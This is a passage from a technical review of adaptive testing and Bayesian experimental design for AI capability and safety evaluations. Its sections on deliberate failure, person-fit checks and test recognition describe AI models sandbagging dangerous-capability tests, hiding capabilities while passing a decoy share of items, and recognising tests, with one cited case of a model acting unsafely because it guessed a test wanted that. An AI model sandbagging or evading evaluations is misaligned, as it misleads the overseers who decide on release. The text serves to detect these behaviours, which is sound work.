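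A high rank correlation also allows errors that would matter for safety. With ten models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 165

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If every model swaps places with a neighbour, ρ is still 0.94. If the model with the most hazardous knowledge drops from first place to fourth and the next three each move up one, Σd² is 12 and ρ is 0.93. A test could make that mistake and still clear the 0.90 threshold.

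The ranking may also rest on very small differences. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. The response model's ability estimates for these 67 span nearly five units, but their rates of unsafe answers range from about 1 to about 43 in 1,000.

The six-item test on AIR-Bench can cover at most six of the benchmark's 314 risk categories. Six items are enough to rank the models because a model that refuses more requests in one category tends to refuse more in the others. But if a model were unsafe in only one category, the test would almost certainly miss it. Dangerous capabilities may well be uneven in this way, since a model could be weak at most of biology and still be very good at the one step that holds attackers back.

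Preparing the data can remove the most important items before selection begins. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop items as uninformative if all the models had the same result, as do Li and colleagues, and Spagliardi and colleagues when they build fixed subsets. This is mostly harmless on a refusal benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test it would remove every task that no earlier model has managed, and a pass on one of those tasks is what the evaluator is looking for.

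Hofmann and colleagues describe a related limit. If no model in the panel has solved certain items, the response model assigns them all about the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model will quickly reach those items, and the test can't then rank them by difficulty. They recommend updating the response model regularly with results from newer models.

Average errors can also hide a sudden gain on the hardest questions. For the production agent, the best adaptive test with 200 questions had an average error of 1.03 points, or about five questions out of 519. If a new version suddenly passed the five hardest questions, its full score would rise by slightly less than that error. For dangerous capabilities, the most useful thing to measure would be whether short tests lead to the same release decisions as the full benchmark, which the study did not test and leaves to future work.

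### Adaptive tests and fixed short tests

An evaluator can also choose one short, informative set of items in advance and give it to every model. Spagliardi and colleagues built such sets by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the sum of the standard errors of the calibration models' abilities. This cut the number of items by 99.8% on AIR-Bench and by 80–92% on the other benchmarks where it reached a correlation of 0.90, excluding HarmBench. Choosing the items with the most total Fisher information worked less well. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 items chosen that way had a correlation of 0.68 with the full ranking, compared with 0.87 for the step-by-step method, which accounts for what the earlier items already measure.

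Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of the main factors behind their safety scores. The refusal test had an error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items, and the truthfulness test had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.048. The contextual harm test was barely better than random items, with an error of 0.065 compared with 0.067.

Adaptive tests usually need fewer items than fixed tests for the same accuracy, but they aren't always cheaper. Both need calibration data to choose items by Fisher information, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks may not have a calibrated item bank. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the whole benchmark if it is small or the evaluator will use it only once.

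Adaptive tests also take longer, because each choice depends on the previous result. Most of the delay comes from waiting for answers, as the calculation is quick (Li and colleagues' system spent between 9 and 76 seconds per model on it). If each task takes an agent ten hours, ten adaptive tasks take more than four days, while a fixed set of ten can run in parallel and finish in ten hours. An evaluator can reduce the delay by choosing several items at a time, but the test then adapts less often.

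Fixed tests are more vulnerable to leaks than adaptive ones, since anyone who learns the 25 items knows the whole test. Li and colleagues found that two models taking their adaptive test shared only 11–24% of their items on average. But adaptive testing exposes more of the bank over time. Giving the same fixed 25-item test twenty times exposes only those 25 items, while twenty adaptive tests could expose several hundred.

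With a small bank, adaptive testing offers much less protection. In an 84-question bank on computer security, every model had to answer all 84 questions to meet the strictest precision limit. Under the loosest limit, models answered about 30 questions each and still shared 45% of them. Most dangerous-capability banks with hard, expert-written items are likely to have this problem.

Fixed tests make models easier to compare because every model answers the same items. The developers of the production agent chose fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions for this reason, even though adaptive testing was more accurate. They could also see which questions a new version had started to fail, run all the questions in parallel, and know the workload in advance. The subsets also worked on five other families of agents without recalibration. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, versus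 1.86 for random selection.

Adaptive tests can give different models different items, so any comparison between models depends on the response model. *Are We Testing Too Much?* warns that some adaptive methods are reliable only if their historical data are well calibrated. For dangerous capabilities, the evaluator may care about particular items as well as the overall estimate. If a new model completes a step of an attack that its predecessor couldn't, that is important evidence in itself, but an adaptive test may never have given both models that step.

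## When the response model misdescribes the model being tested

If the response model is wrong, an evaluator running an adaptive test may pick uninformative items and misread the answers. Running more items doesn't necessarily help, because the posterior usually keeps narrowing even when it is settling on the wrong value. The error can come from the panel, the item bank, the grader, the test set-up or the tested model's own behavior.

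### Small panels

When an evaluator picks the items with the highest estimated discriminations, some are chosen only because their estimates happened to be too high. In the split-panel check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the top AdvBench items kept only 68% of their discrimination even with priors. The top HarmBench items kept 76% with priors and 38% without.

Peak Fisher information grows with the square of discrimination, so an item that keeps 68% of its discrimination has less than half the expected information. The true standard error of the ability estimate is then about 1.5 times the reported one. Each half of that panel had up to 96 models, far more than most dangerous-capability tests could use.

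Smaller panels give less stable estimates. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) calibrated 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, on 29 models. Between 14% and 26% of the discrimination estimates exceeded 5, depending on where the fitting procedure started, and the team capped these at 5. The difficulty estimates also changed with the starting point, but the top-ranked models stayed the same.

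An evaluator can allow for this uncertainty when calculating the expected information gain. Suppose the best estimate is that models pass item B 10% of the time without a skill and 80% with it, but true rates of 30% and 60% are equally plausible. The average rates are then 20% and 70%, and the expected gain, at even odds that the model has the skill, falls from 0.40 to 0.19 bits. Uncertainty about an item therefore reduces the expected gain, as noise does, so a well-calibrated item can be a better choice than one that merely looks more discriminating.

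In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) applied the same idea to Fisher information, using 12 models and 29,309 items. When calculated from the best estimates alone, information at the strongest model's ability was almost zero for 88% of items. Averaging over plausible difficulties reduced that share to 6.5%. It also raised the rank agreement between 200 selected items and the full benchmark from 0.53 to 0.77 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings). Random sets of 200 still did better, at about 0.87. Mandujano Reyes points out that any reasonable subset can easily recover the full ranking, because that ranking came from the same fitted model. The 12 models were also hard to tell apart, since the posterior separated only 2 of the 66 pairs with 95% confidence.

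### Panels of close relatives

A panel is effectively even smaller if its members resemble each other. In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from four developers 84 game-development tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They estimate that 79% of the variance in ability (interval 71% to 87%) lay between the developers' model families, and the rest between versions within a family. The response model included a family level, but this did not create the result, since the share was still 76% without that level and dropped to 25% when they shuffled the family labels at random.

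By the usual correction for clustered samples, 13 models this similar provide only as much information as four or five unrelated ones. Models in a family share training data and tools, so an item may seem to separate stronger models from weaker ones only because one developer trained its models on something similar. A pass on that item could then be weak evidence of capability in a model from another developer.

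Testing the response model on randomly chosen held-out models can hide this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated on a random three quarters of a panel that includes 36 Qwen models, so a held-out Qwen model would typically have had more than two dozen other Qwen models in the calibration set. The errors they measured may therefore understate the error for a model from a new developer. Holding out all of one developer's models at a time would be a harder and more relevant test.

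Adding a family level to the response model, as Turkel and colleagues did, prevents it from treating models from the same family as independent evidence. But it can't make up for a lack of variety in the sample. Fixing that requires models from more developers, even if some of those models are weak.

### More than one ability

A response model with a single ability assumes that the tested model's results on one kind of item predict its results on every other kind. On Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight safety benchmarks, adding a second factor raised the explained variance from 47% to 69%, and a third added less. Among the three factors, refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with the handling of harm in context and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

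These correlations limit what one kind of item can reveal about another. If two abilities have a joint normal prior with correlation ρ, even perfect knowledge of one provides only

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

bits about the other. That is 0.40 bits for a correlation of 0.65 and 1.20 bits for a correlation of 0.9. A thousand refusal items therefore can't provide more than 0.40 bits about how a model handles harm in context. A one-ability model would nevertheless report a smaller standard error after each of them. The same limit applies to textbook questions that stand in for laboratory skill.

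Academic questions seem to depend more on a single ability. Sharma and colleagues tested whether the eight subjects in Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers. In simulations with only one ability, the labels explained 3.1% on average and more than 4.2% in only one simulation out of twenty. This check would detect separate abilities 79% of the time if their correlation was 0.8, but only about a third of the time if it was 0.9.

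In another of their checks, however, models' accuracies in two subjects had a median rank correlation of 0.43, whereas simulations that assumed a single ability averaged 0.68. A single ability therefore summarizes the benchmark fairly well but not completely, and a model could still be unusually strong in one subject.

Models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in which tasks they solve. The top five models in OpenGameEval had pass rates within 1.1 percentage points of each other, at about 51%. If a task counts as solved when a model passes most of its 16 attempts, 27 tasks were solved by all five models and 58 by at least one. For five identical models, the typical figures would have been 37 and 47. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of the 13 models at writing scripts but eighth at changing the game scene. If scene changes were the bottleneck in an attack, the overall score would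 misrepresent the risk.

Response models with several abilities address this, but they need more data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one directly to the answers, which meant estimating up to about 25,000 parameters from only 134 models. They relied instead on a simpler method, estimating one ability per benchmark and then looking for factors among those abilities. An evaluator with a dozen models could do something similar by deciding in advance which skills matter and reporting a separate estimate for each.

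### Models stronger than the panel

Developers most need dangerous-capability tests for models stronger than any before them, which is where calibration is weakest. On Humanity's Last Exam, measurement precision peaked at an ability of −0.35, though the exact position depended on where the fitting started. Precision dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest of the 29 models were. Before fitting, Sharma and colleagues removed another 85 questions that all 29 models had failed. Engineering questions had the largest share of their information above 0, at 69%, but there were only 18 of them.

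Keeping the unsolved items raises a different problem, because failures on them don't show how much stronger a model would have to be to succeed. OpenGameEval has six tasks that none of the 13 models solved, although human-written solutions passed the checks. With no passes in 208 attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the panel's average pass rate on it is below about 1.4%.

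The estimates for these six tasks therefore depend almost entirely on the prior. With Turkel and colleagues' main prior, the tasks had difficulties of about 2.3 and discriminations of about 6.3. With a looser prior, the difficulties were about 11.8 and the discriminations about 1.3. In both cases, all six were among the 12 tasks with the highest estimated discriminations, although the panel's answers contained no evidence that these six discriminate at all. A selection rule that treated the estimates as reliable might select these tasks too readily under one prior and never select them under the other.

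It would be safer to treat the parameters of unsolved tasks as unknown and set aside part of the budget for running them, whatever their rank. A pass on one of them is easy to interpret even without a response model, because it shows that the new model can do something no earlier one could.

Evaluators also need new items near the frontier, and aiming for tasks that models pass half the time isn't enough. Among 22 OpenGameEval tasks of middling difficulty, discrimination had almost no correlation with pass rate (0.12). The tasks that separated models best had requirements that the prompt implied but did not state. For example, one prompt asked for friendly fire in a laser-tag game without saying that it had to work for every blaster.

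### Grader errors

A grader that records the wrong result 10% of the time changes item B's pass rates from 10% and 80% to 18% and 74%, which lowers the expected information gain at even odds from 0.40 to 0.24 bits. If the same grader scored the panel, the calibration already includes these errors and the likelihood is still right. The likelihood becomes wrong if the evaluator changes the grader or the grader makes different mistakes on the new model. An evaluator who still assumed rates of 10% and 80% would be 89% sure after a pass that the model has the skill, when the correct figure is 80%.

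Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from the same models several times and measured how often the recorded results changed. The median was 2.8% on the Do-Not-Answer benchmark, where a classifier graded the answers, and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the grader measures how similar an answer is to reference answers. Some of this change comes from randomness in the models' answers, but an evaluator would see a 25% change between two runs if chance reversed about 15% of the results in each run.

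Graders can also be consistently lenient. Adding a guessing floor improved the response model's fit, as measured by the Akaike information criterion, on HarmBench but on none of the other seven benchmarks. HarmBench requests have no options to guess from, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the grader may accept some answers regardless of the tested model's ability, which has the same effect on the curve as lucky guesses. Having experts regrade a sample of answers would reveal this error, but repeating the test would not.

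Automatic checks need testing too. Turkel and colleagues ran theirs on game worlds that no model had touched, and five of the 113 scored tasks passed. They kept these tasks because models can still fail them by breaking something that already works. In a dangerous-capability test, a pass that required no work would look like evidence of a skill. An evaluator can catch many faulty items by running each check on a known solution, which should pass, and on an untouched environment, which should fail.

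### Weak elicitation and deliberate failure

The response model assumes that the new model makes as much effort and has as much help as the models in the panel. AISI describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. Prompts and tools that worked well for the panel may therefore work poorly for the new model. The resulting failures look exactly like low ability, and the standard error does not account for this risk.

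One remedy is to choose the set-up as well as the item. For example, the evaluator can repeat a failed item with better tools. If the model then passes, the set-up probably caused the earlier failures. AISI also recommends considering which techniques a given attacker could use. The ability that matters may differ between a novice with a chat window and a skilled team with its own software.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model may fail no matter how good the set-up is. Suppose a model has a skill but fails every item on purpose, and an evaluator who starts at even odds that it has the skill runs several items like B. An honest model with the skill would fail each item 20% of the time, and a model without it 90% of the time, so each failure multiplies the evaluator's odds against the skill by 4.5.

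| Failures in a row | Probability of the skill if sandbagging is ruled out | Probability of the skill if 10% of skilled models always fail on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 15% |
| 20 | below 1 in a trillion | 45% |

An evaluator who assumes the model is not sandbagging and accepts a 5% error rate would stop after two failures. After five failures, the test would seem to have provided almost the full bit of information, but the evaluator's conclusion would be wrong.

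The prior in the last column allows for sandbagging. As failures accumulate, the probability that the model has the skill drops at first, then rises. A model without the skill should pass one item in ten by luck, so a long run of failures suggests that the model is failing on purpose. After 50 failures in a row, the probability that it has the skill would be 95%.

A more careful sandbagger would pass one item in ten to look like a model without the skill. The probability would then settle at about 9% however many items the evaluator runs, because both kinds of model pass at the same rate. More items from the bank would have almost no expected information gain, and the evaluator should look for another kind of evidence. *Below-Chance Blindness*, discussed below, cites work that recovered hidden capabilities by injecting noise into a model.

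Current models can sandbag selectively. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites experiments in which frontier models did worse on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general performance. These experiments show that models can do this when someone wants them to, but not that they do it unprompted.

### Looking for suspicious answers

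Person-fit statistics check whether a model's pattern of answers makes sense for its estimated ability. If a model fails easy items but passes hard ones, something may be wrong even if its total score looks normal. The calculation starts with the log-probability of all the answers at the estimated ability:

l = Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

Here y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and P is the predicted chance of a pass. The score l_z is l minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of l. A very low l_z means that the pattern of passes and fails is improbable.

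Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench requests. They used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the deception made the models look safer rather than less capable. The instruction applied to every request, only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest, or only to requests containing a trigger phrase. They set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of 171 genuine models.

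| Where the model sandbagged | Share of runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest type of harm only | 90% |
| Requests with the trigger phrase only | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

The check caught at least 80% of selective sandbagging runs for each of the three wordings of the instruction, although each wording had only 10 or 11 runs. Uniform sandbagging is harder to catch because a model that is more cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the ability estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of runs of each kind.

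A new model has no earlier estimate, but the evaluator could compare it with its predecessor. The evaluator would notice if the new model did worse, but not if it hid only part of an improvement. False alarms are also a problem, because if 5% of models sandbagged selectively and the check caught 90% of them, only about a third of its alarms would be correct. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only prompted models, and a model trained to evade the check might well succeed.

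Adaptive testing weakens the check because it favours items with P close to 0.5. When P is 0.5, a pass and a fail are equally probable, so neither is surprising, and a test made up only of such items would give the same l for every pattern of answers. An evaluator who wants to use person-fit should therefore add some easy items that the model ought to pass. The check worked about as well with 100 requests as with 196, but nobody has shown that it works with the ten or so items of a very short adaptive test.

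Multiple-choice questions allow another check. A model that knows nothing should get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and it would get three or fewer out of 40 right only 0.5% of the time. A score far below chance therefore suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use the same principle to detect patients who fake memory problems.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models told to underperform. They tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. Llama-3-8B, for example, mostly chose by position, according to *Option-Order Randomisation*. A model that always picks the same letter scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, so the below-chance test would miss it. Shuffling the options would reveal the habit, since a model that understands a question should choose the same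 answer wherever it appears.

### How well models recognise tests

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best, so models released since may do better still.

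These models answered a direct question, and they may not consider whether they are being tested during an actual test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, looked for such thoughts in models' reasoning during hazardous tasks. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn tasks and 6% of tasks in which it controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of these cases. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others.

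The difference could mean that suspicion makes models more careful, or that the most obviously dangerous tasks both arouse suspicion and are the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right behavior might be to refuse, then poured the liquid anyway because it guessed that the test called for it.

Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which such thoughts had little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that different benchmarks for test recognition measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement.

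Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so reasoning that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. Test recognition has already affected at least one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

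Most of this research is about how safely models behave, with much less on whether they hide capabilities when they recognise a test. An evaluator could still consider recognisability when choosing items. The method in EvalDetectBench can measure how recognisable each benchmark is, and if two items have similar expected gains, the one that looks more like ordinary work is the better choice.

### Criteria that allow for a wrong likelihood

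Two recent methods build distrust of the likelihood into both the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the likelihood with a loss function ℓ, which is large when a result fits a value of θ badly:

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ωℓ)

The learning rate ω controls how much each result counts. If the loss ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and ω is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and an ω of 0.5, the update uses the square root of the likelihood, so a pass on item B raises the probability of the skill from 50% to 74% instead of 89%. Barlas and colleagues then choose the experiment they expect to change these more cautious beliefs the most, giving less weight to results that the loss function marks as suspect.

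The method was tested on four simulated problems, both with a correct model and with outliers or noise of a kind the model didn't assume. In a study of drug concentrations, half of the measurements could be outliers. A version that gives less weight to extreme measurements often predicted best when the model was wrong, but it did worse than ordinary Bayesian design when the model was right because it learned more slowly. That version requires the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the outcome, which doesn't exist when the outcome is pass or fail.

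Pass/fail items could use the simpler version that only lowers ω. With ω set to 0.6, it did well on a problem in which a simulated person chooses between two baskets of goods. In the drug study, where ω was 0.2, its predictions got worse as data accumulated under a wrong model. The experimenter has to set ω before seeing any data, and Barlas and colleagues have no general method for choosing it. The calculations also take a lot of computation, especially when there are many unknown quantities.

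*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a game in which the experimenter chooses a design and an adversary then changes the joint distribution of θ and the outcome to make that design as uninformative as possible. The adversary's distribution must stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed one. The best design has the largest worst-case information gain.

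The solution replaces the expected information gain with a quantity called Sibson's α-mutual information:

I_α = α / (α − 1) × log₂ Σ_y [Σ_θ p(θ) p(y | θ)^α]^(1/α)

A larger budget means a smaller α, which lies between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected information gain. The matching update raises the likelihood to the power α, just as Barlas and colleagues' simpler version raises it to the power ω. When α is close to 1, the new criterion is roughly the ordinary gain minus a penalty for how much the gain varies from one result to another.

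This can change which item an evaluator picks. Suppose item T is a long agent task that models never pass without the skill and pass 55% of the time with it. At even odds, its expected information gain is 0.35 bits, less than item B's 0.40. With an α of 0.5, T scores 0.26 and B only 0.23. B loses more because a lucky pass or a careless failure can be strong evidence for the wrong conclusion, whereas a pass on T can't be luck. This criterion therefore favors hard agent tasks that are almost impossible to pass by accident somewhat more than expected information gain does.

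Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated a comparison of two success rates in which the results varied more than the assumed model allowed. Repeated runs of a language model can depart from their predicted pass rate in the same way. With the best design for each value of α, the average error fell from 0.106 under the ordinary method to 0.071 when α was 0.115, then rose to 0.075 when α was 0.056. In a linear regression with more extreme noise than expected, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The ordinary method's posteriors were overconfident in both problems, and lowering α improved their calibration.

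Caution can lead to odd designs. With 100 participants to divide between two groups and an α of 0.147, the maximin criterion assigned all of them to one group, while Barlas and colleagues' criterion split them 39 to 61. The maximin design had a slightly lower average error, 0.071 against 0.076, but collected no data on the other group. Like ω, α must be chosen in advance, and the method plans only one experiment at a time. Neither team tested its method on language models.

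These methods work best for modest errors such as noisy graders and imprecise item parameters. They could also help when a computer searches through many possible items, since the search may otherwise favour those on which the likelihood is most wrong. But they offer little protection against sandbagging. With an ω or α of 0.5, five deliberate failures on items like B lower the probability of the skill to 2.3% instead of 0.05%, and five more lower it to 0.05%.

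A larger budget for the adversary wouldn't solve this. For item B, a budget of 0.51 bits already lets the adversary make the pass rate 45% with or without the skill, so the worst-case gain is zero. A world in which every skilled model fails on purpose is 1.16 bits away from the assumed one, so any budget large enough to include it would make item B look worthless, and the criterion could no longer help the evaluator choose. It is more useful to include sandbagging in the response model as a separate possibility, with its own prior probability, and to spend part of the evaluation budget on evidence that the tested model can't easily fake.

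## What it costs to estimate information gain by simulation

Every expected information gain calculated so far has been an exact sum over a few ability levels and outcomes. Exact sums are enough for most adaptive tests, but not when there are too many outcomes or abilities to list, or when nobody has a formula for the chance of a pass. The evaluator then has to simulate the test, which can take more resources than running it.

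### Exact sums on a grid

For a pass/fail item and a single ability, the evaluator divides the ability scale into levels and calculates

EIG = H(Σ wᵢPᵢ) − Σ wᵢH(Pᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the current probability of level i, and Pᵢ is the chance that a model at that level passes. For item K in the three-round adaptive test, the expected information gain is 1 − 0.637 = 0.363 bits. Computing the gain for a bank of 200 items on a grid of 100 levels requires 20,000 evaluations of the logistic formula, which take a laptop a few milliseconds.

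The grid becomes impractical when ability is a vector. With 100 levels per ability, two abilities need 10,000 grid points, three need a million and five need ten billion. The usual solution is to draw abilities at random from the current posterior and average over the draws.

Free-text answers are harder because there are too many to sum over. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Often, though, a grader scores the text as pass or fail, or from 0 to 4, so the sum only has to cover two or five possible scores. Summing over the texts is a problem only if the evaluator wants to use the information in the text itself.

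### Nested Monte Carlo

When there are too many outcomes to list, the evaluator can simulate some of them. The gain is the average of log₂ p(y | θ) − log₂ p(y) over pairs of an ability and an outcome. The evaluator draws an ability θₙ from the current posterior, simulates an outcome yₙ for it, and repeats this N times. The response model supplies p(yₙ | θₙ). The overall probability p(yₙ) is itself an average over abilities, so the evaluator estimates it from M further draws θ′:

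EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ [log₂ p(yₙ | θₙ) − log₂((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θ′ₙₘ))]

This is nested Monte Carlo, so called because it has one average inside another. It takes roughly N × M likelihood evaluations per item.

The estimate is too high on average because the formula subtracts its second term, which is too low on average. The inner average is sometimes above p(yₙ) and sometimes below it, and an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For item B, whose true gain at even odds is 0.397 bits, the average estimate is 0.90 bits with one inner draw, 0.44 with ten and 0.40 with a hundred.

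Items that are impossible to pass by luck, such as the long agent task T, can make the estimated gain infinite. This happens when the simulated outcome is a pass and all M inner draws lack the skill, because the inner average is then zero. With ten inner draws, it happens in about one in a thousand simulated passes. Including θₙ in the inner average prevents this, but makes the estimate too low on average instead of too high. The result is the contrastive bound used in gradient-based design.

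Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, worked out how quickly the error shrinks. For smooth problems, the mean squared error is of the order of

1/N + 1/M²

If M stays fixed while N grows, the estimate converges to a wrong value. In the long run, it is best to make N proportional to M², and the squared error then falls as the total number of evaluations to the power −2/3. Reducing the typical error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times as many evaluations, compared with a hundred times as many for ordinary Monte Carlo. A different split can be better at realistic sample sizes. In one of their examples, with a total of between a thousand and ten million samples, the best results came from using relatively more samples for the inner average than this rule recommends.

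In their 2023 survey, Rainforth and colleagues describe a way to remove the bias. The exact gain can be written as a crude estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each based on twice as many inner draws as the one before. The computer picks one term of the series at random, calculates it, and divides it by the probability of having picked it. The average over many picks converges to the exact gain at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate. Occasionally, however, the computer picks a term far down the series, which takes a lot of computation.

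### A simpler estimator for pass/fail items

Pass/fail items don't need the nesting. The evaluator draws N abilities, asks the response model for the probability of every outcome at each one, and uses the same draws for both terms:

EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ Σᵧ p(y | θₙ) log₂ p(y | θₙ) − Σᵧ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y)

Here p̄(y) is the average of p(y | θₙ) over the draws. For two outcomes, the estimate uses the grid formula with random points instead of grid points. Rainforth and colleagues proved that the estimate's squared error falls in proportion to 1/N and confirmed the advantage on a model from psychology experiments.

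Even on item B, which is simple, this estimator needs far fewer evaluations than nested Monte Carlo. With 100 draws, it evaluates 100 ability values and has a typical error of about 0.007 bits. Nested Monte Carlo with 10,000 outer and 100 inner draws needs a million evaluations and has a typical error of about 0.010 bits. The simpler estimator also works for graded scores, such as the 33 possible results of a run of "The Last Ones", if the response model gives a probability for each.

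### When the likelihood itself has to be simulated

Both estimators require the evaluator to calculate p(y | θ). *Expected information gain estimation via density approximations* (Li, Baptista and Marzouk, 2024) distinguishes three situations of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the experimenter can calculate both the likelihood and the prior. In the next, the experimenter can calculate the prior but can only simulate outcomes. In the hardest, both are available only as samples. A test with a fitted response model is in the easiest situation. If the items are new and the evaluator can only run a stand-in model and see whether it passes, the test is in one of the harder two.

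The bias returns if an evaluator takes the obvious approach to a pass/fail item, which is to simulate it several times at each ability and use the observed pass rate. Suppose the evaluator runs ten simulations at each of 100 abilities for item C, the ambiguous question that every model passes half the time. The observed pass rates vary by chance, so ability seems to affect them, and the useless item appears to provide 0.076 bits, more than ten times the true gain from item A.

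The inflation is about 0.72/R bits, where R is the number of simulations per ability, and it is similar for all pass/fail items whose pass rates aren't close to 0 or 1. It therefore matters little when an evaluator compares items with very different gains, but it matters more when the evaluator divides gain by price, because a useless item that costs nine cents would look like excellent value. The evaluator can subtract the expected inflation, or run about 720 simulations per ability to reduce it to about 0.001 bits. Multiple-choice questions allow a cheaper solution if the stand-in model reveals the probability it gives to each option, because one call then supplies the whole distribution of outcomes.

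Newer methods train a neural network on simulated outcomes so that each simulation also improves the estimates at nearby abilities and designs. *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Klein, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. One trains two networks to predict outcomes, the first with θ as an input and the second without it. The estimated gain is the average log ratio of their predictions, with no inner average. Another trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of θ and outcome from mismatched ones, which estimates the same ratio directly. Li and colleagues show that two-stage methods based on fitted densities can converge faster than nested Monte Carlo if the experimenter divides the simulations well between training and averaging.

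Klein and colleagues tested their approach on standard simulated problems. In one, the experimenter places ten sensors in turn to locate two hidden sources on a plane. Their fastest version gained about 16% more information than the best published method, which trains a network in advance to choose the sensor positions. In three and five dimensions the two performed about equally well. Choosing a single design takes 12,000 steps, each with 256 candidates and three simulated outcomes per candidate, or about nine million simulations. A graphics card can handle that many if the simulator is a formula, but if each simulation were a language-model call at nine cents, they would cost about $830,000. Klein and colleagues also assume that the simulator is differentiable, which a pass/fail test is not.

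Language models can also act as the simulator. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the results of biology experiments, and found that its predictions worked better than samples of real results for choosing experiments. Those experiments were meant to test whether a biological hypothesis is true, not to measure how capable an AI model is.

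Estimation from samples alone has limits that no algorithm can avoid. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) proves several for a family of quantities that includes information gain. One result implies that if the true gain is G bits, a confidence interval based on N samples, with no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, will usually be at least G − 2 log₂ N bits wide. This matters when experiments reveal a great deal at once, but hardly at all for a capability test with 100 hypotheses, because the gain can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and this minimum width falls to zero with about ten samples. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) instead derives bounds from Fisher information matrices, for problems in which neither the prior nor the likelihood is easy to calculate.

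### Counting the calls

With 200 candidate items and 100 hypotheses about the model's ability, choosing one item requires 20,000 likelihood evaluations. The compute required depends on what each likelihood evaluation involves.

| One likelihood evaluation | Cost of 20,000 |
|---|---|
| A logistic formula | Practically nothing |
| One language-model call at $0.09 | $1,800 |
| Ten such calls, to estimate a pass rate | $18,000 |
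| One agent run at $85 | $1.7 million |

Giving all 200 questions to the tested model would cost $18, at nine cents each. The simulation costs a hundred times as much because it runs every question once for each of the 100 hypotheses. The ratio is the same for agent tasks, where the simulation costs $1.7 million and testing the model on every task costs $17,000. Simulating with language-model calls therefore saves money only if the calls are much cheaper than the runs they replace, or if the evaluator can spread their cost over many tests. A cheap model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which ran "The Last Ones" for about a seventieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, brings the cost of simulation closer to that of testing. But if experts have to grade the tested model's answers, they would have to grade the simulated answers too.

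The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the simulations for every choice of item. An answer changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but usually not the pass rates under each one, so one table of 200 by 100 pass rates can serve for the whole test and for models tested later. A calibrated item bank is useful for the same reason. The table stops working if the chance of a pass depends on earlier answers, or if the posterior becomes so narrow that it falls between the original hypotheses.

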